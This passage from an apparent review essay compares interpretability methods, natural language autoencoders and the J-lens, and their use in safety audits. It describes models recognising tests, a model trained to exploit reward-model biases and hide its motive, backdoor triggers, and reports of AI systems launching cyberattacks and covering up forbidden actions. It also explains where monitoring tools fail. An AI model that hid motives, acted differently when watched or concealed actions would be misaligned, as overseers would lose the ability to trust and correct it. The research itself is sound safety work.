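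That edit contained the word they wanted Claude to produce, so it may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and Claude gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude more likely to give an odd number. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

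### Looking for unspoken suspicions

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. To measure how often Claude recognises a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any token referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never voiced suspicion in that test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

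These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If a grader wrongly flags one description in 1,000 and reads 50 descriptions of each response, it will wrongly flag about 5% of responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as a rough noise floor, and they don't interpret the rates as Claude's degree of belief. Changes in the rate are better evidence. The rate rose when the researchers steered Claude's activations towards representing a test and fell when they steered the other way. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

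The method can also miss suspicions that Claude states openly. In a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measurement detected suspicion of being tested less often than Claude stated it in writing. Random sampling explains part of this, since few of the sampled tokens fell near those statements. But even the descriptions of nearby tokens showed no sign of the suspicion, so finding none elsewhere is weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

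### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent find a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and to hide why. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting known errors in reward models.

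Anthropic reports that the agent won 12–15% of the time with NLAs but no access to the target's training data. Without NLAs, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. An SAE trained on the same kind of generic text didn't reliably help. It had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but the agents didn't find a feature for the motive behind those habits.

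This is a large relative improvement, but most audits still failed. Ten independent audits, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 75% chance of finding the motive at least once, but the developer would then have to work out which report to believe. NLAs didn't noticeably help the agent find more of the odd habits, and an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. When the agent could search only the pretraining documents, which included the fake study, searching worked well and NLAs added nothing. When it could search all of the target's training data, it mostly looked in data from later stages of training, and NLAs raised its success rate.

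The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. It might have added that knowledge to its successful descriptions without finding it in the activations. An auditor might not care where the knowledge came from, but it affects whether these descriptions are evidence that NLAs read activations. Researchers could test this by giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 as it writes a chocolate recipe.

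### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

If the verbaliser wrote "a baking recipe" whenever the text was about dogs, and the reconstructor had learned to turn that phrase into the activation for dogs, the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false, and the training objective has no term that penalises this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording. But these tests can't detect a code like the one for dogs, because a French translation of "a baking recipe" is still about baking.

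*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports an attempt to create such an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For one version, Claude wrote its usual guesses for the initial training. For the other, Claude had instructions to make every statement false. A judge model then checked how many of each NLA's claims fitted the text:

| Initial guesses | FVE before joint training | FVE after | Claims that fit the text before | Claims that fit after |
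|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although one was about ten times as likely to produce a claim that fitted the text. Joint training also made the normal version less accurate as its reconstructions improved.

Training did remove statements that carried no information. In another version, the researchers ended each of Claude's guesses with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It used some of the limited space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement, however, can remain if it varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor can use.

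The scores were probably high partly because the descriptions usually quoted the current token correctly, even when everything else was invented. An NLA that started from only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which describes this token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of the score may therefore come from identifying a word already in the prompt.

Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate than the one for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. About 64% of its claims about the theme of a text fit, compared with 28% of claims that name an entity and 24% of claims about details. Its FVE was only 0.61 despite this higher accuracy, which is another sign that reconstruction is a poor measure of whether an NLA's claims are true.

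Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that individual claims are unreliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, especially those that recur across neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims are more often true. They also found that deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was too noisy to use for verifying a particular claim.

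The researchers think an NLA's unprompted remarks deserve more weight than its answers to a direct question, because a question suggests what to say. When they retrained verbalisers to answer questions, rewording a question could shift the scores by about ten points. They also suggest that a verbaliser might report what a deceptive model would conceal, because training rewards the verbaliser for describing the activation fully.

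These replies are reasonable, but the accuracy figures cover only claims about the text. Nobody knows how often a claim such as "the model suspects a test" is true. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* attributes confabulation to the reward, which never penalises a false claim that the reconstructor can decode. Penalising claims that contradict the text might help, but it could also teach the verbaliser to avoid claims that anyone can check.

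The descriptions may also leave out something important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it. An NLA can also produce more text than researchers can read. At about 500 tokens per activation, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce 5 million tokens of description.

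### One map for each layer

The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the output of neurons, doesn't need a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces it as a way to find what a model is ready to put into words.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes one number in the residual stream at layer 20. This changes the stream at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The table of all such effects is called a Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average it over many tokens in 1,000 prompts:

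J = average of (change in the final stream, now or later / change in the stream at this layer)

The result is one fixed matrix, J, for each layer. To read an activation h, the method multiplies it by J, rescales the result, and then applies the model's unembedding, which gives every word or word fragment in the vocabulary a score. An older tool, the logit lens, skips J. It works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones.

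Averaging separates what an activation represents from how the network uses it on one prompt. Suppose that pushing the stream in a certain direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 on each of 100 prompts. On only one of them, which asks how many legs the animal has, it also raises the score of "eight" by 6. The averages are 2 for "spider" and 0.06 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

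When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as predicted on 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

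The same swap can work for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because Claude represents small numbers in a way the lens doesn't capture.

### What the J-lens can't see

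The researchers call the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions can account for its J-space component. It never made up more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. To find out how much it matters, they built representations of concepts without using the lens, split each into a J-space component and the rest, and repeated the swaps:

| What they swapped | Changed which item Claude said it was thinking of | Changed the answer to a two-step question |
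|---|---|---|
| The J-lens direction | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |

In the first column, a swap counts as successful if the new item reached Claude's top five words; in the second, the new answer had to come first. The J-space component contained only about 7% of the variance in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second, so a small part of an activation can have most of the effect on an answer. This is a problem for NLAs because, even with an FVE of 0.7, the missing 30% could be important.

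Much of the model's behavior still depends on the rest of the activation. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The language name was visible in the lens during both tasks, but only naming the author depended on it.

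Sometimes the lens doesn't show the relevant information. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

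The J-lens can therefore reveal a thought that Claude hasn't expressed, as long as Claude is ready to express it. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations sometimes exposed harmful behaviour that Claude had kept in check. But if a model had learned to misbehave as automatically as Claude wraps lines, the lens might show nothing. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express.

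Anthropic released an improved version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. To reduce noise in the average, it groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the noisy groups. The J++ lens still uses one matrix per layer, and in Anthropic's tests it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

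Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues wrote outside commentaries on the J-lens work, as did Neel Nanda, whose commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, treats the lens as a technique separately from the J-space as a claim about how models work. The distinction is useful because the lens could be a good tool even if the comparison with a "global workspace" in the human brain is wrong.

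### Why two large teams changed direction

NLAs and the J-lens suit the work that Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams now favour. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced DeepMind's move away from full reverse engineering. The team now judges its methods by whether they help with proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for a real safety goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new methods only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check what they found.

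*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. This result supports trying simple methods first. It is little evidence about whether people could fully understand a network, because steering can change a behaviour without showing how the network produces it.

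Anthropic's team announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also launched cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they can get a possible answer from a tool that reads one activation long before anyone could explain the whole network.

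*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the approach that DeepMind's team recommends. It argues that if researchers must always compare their methods with simpler ones that ignore a model's insides, they will keep only the methods that win, whether or not those lead to understanding. Its example is NLAs, which it says fail as explanations because no one can trace a description to part of an activation, and as practical tools because the verbaliser can invent the very thoughts a monitor is looking for. The auditing game is some evidence that NLAs are useful in practice, since the agents did better with them than without them.

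Cammarata would rather have agents experiment on a network's own neurons than study it through a second model, such as an SAE or an NLA. Cammarata reports finding similarly clean neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If so, a frontier model's size is a weaker reason to give up on understanding it through its parts.

The two programmes are compatible. Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons, which relied on the J-lens, in the same year as NLAs. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, which The Information reported, also suggest that large AI companies are still interested in neurons.

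### Reading a state and explaining a computation

An NLA can save a lot of work for someone who wants to know what a model represents at one moment, because it doesn't need a list of units, a description of each unit, or a way to combine thousands of descriptions. The Russian example is a case of automated interpretability without dividing the network into small pieces, because the NLA's text led people to a cause they could confirm in the training data.

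Explaining how the model got into that state is a different task. The J-lens shows that Claude reached 21 before 42 and 49, which gives a rough outline of the calculation, but it doesn't show how Claude added 4 and 17. To explain how Llama adds months, Feucht and colleagues had to look at particular neurons.

The difference matters most for predicting mistakes. Gao and colleagues predicted that their model would make a mistake on long nested lists because they knew it averaged its bracket signal. An NLA might have described the same model as "keeping track of open brackets", which would have been true but not enough to predict the mistake.

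A person can check the J-lens one word at a time, for example by swapping "spider" for "ant" and seeing whether the model's answer changes. In that sense, the lens divides an activation into pieces that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary, but these pieces are only a small part of what the activation contains.

Researchers have no similar check for an NLA. Its verbaliser is as large as the model it describes, and no sentence it writes corresponds to a known part of the activation. Someone who doubts the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario" can only test it from the outside, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they made prompts more realistic. They knew which way the result should move if the NLA was right. Researchers wouldn't know what to change to test for a hidden goal that nobody has thought of. They could try to trace how the verbaliser produced its sentence,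 but then they would have to divide the verbaliser into pieces.
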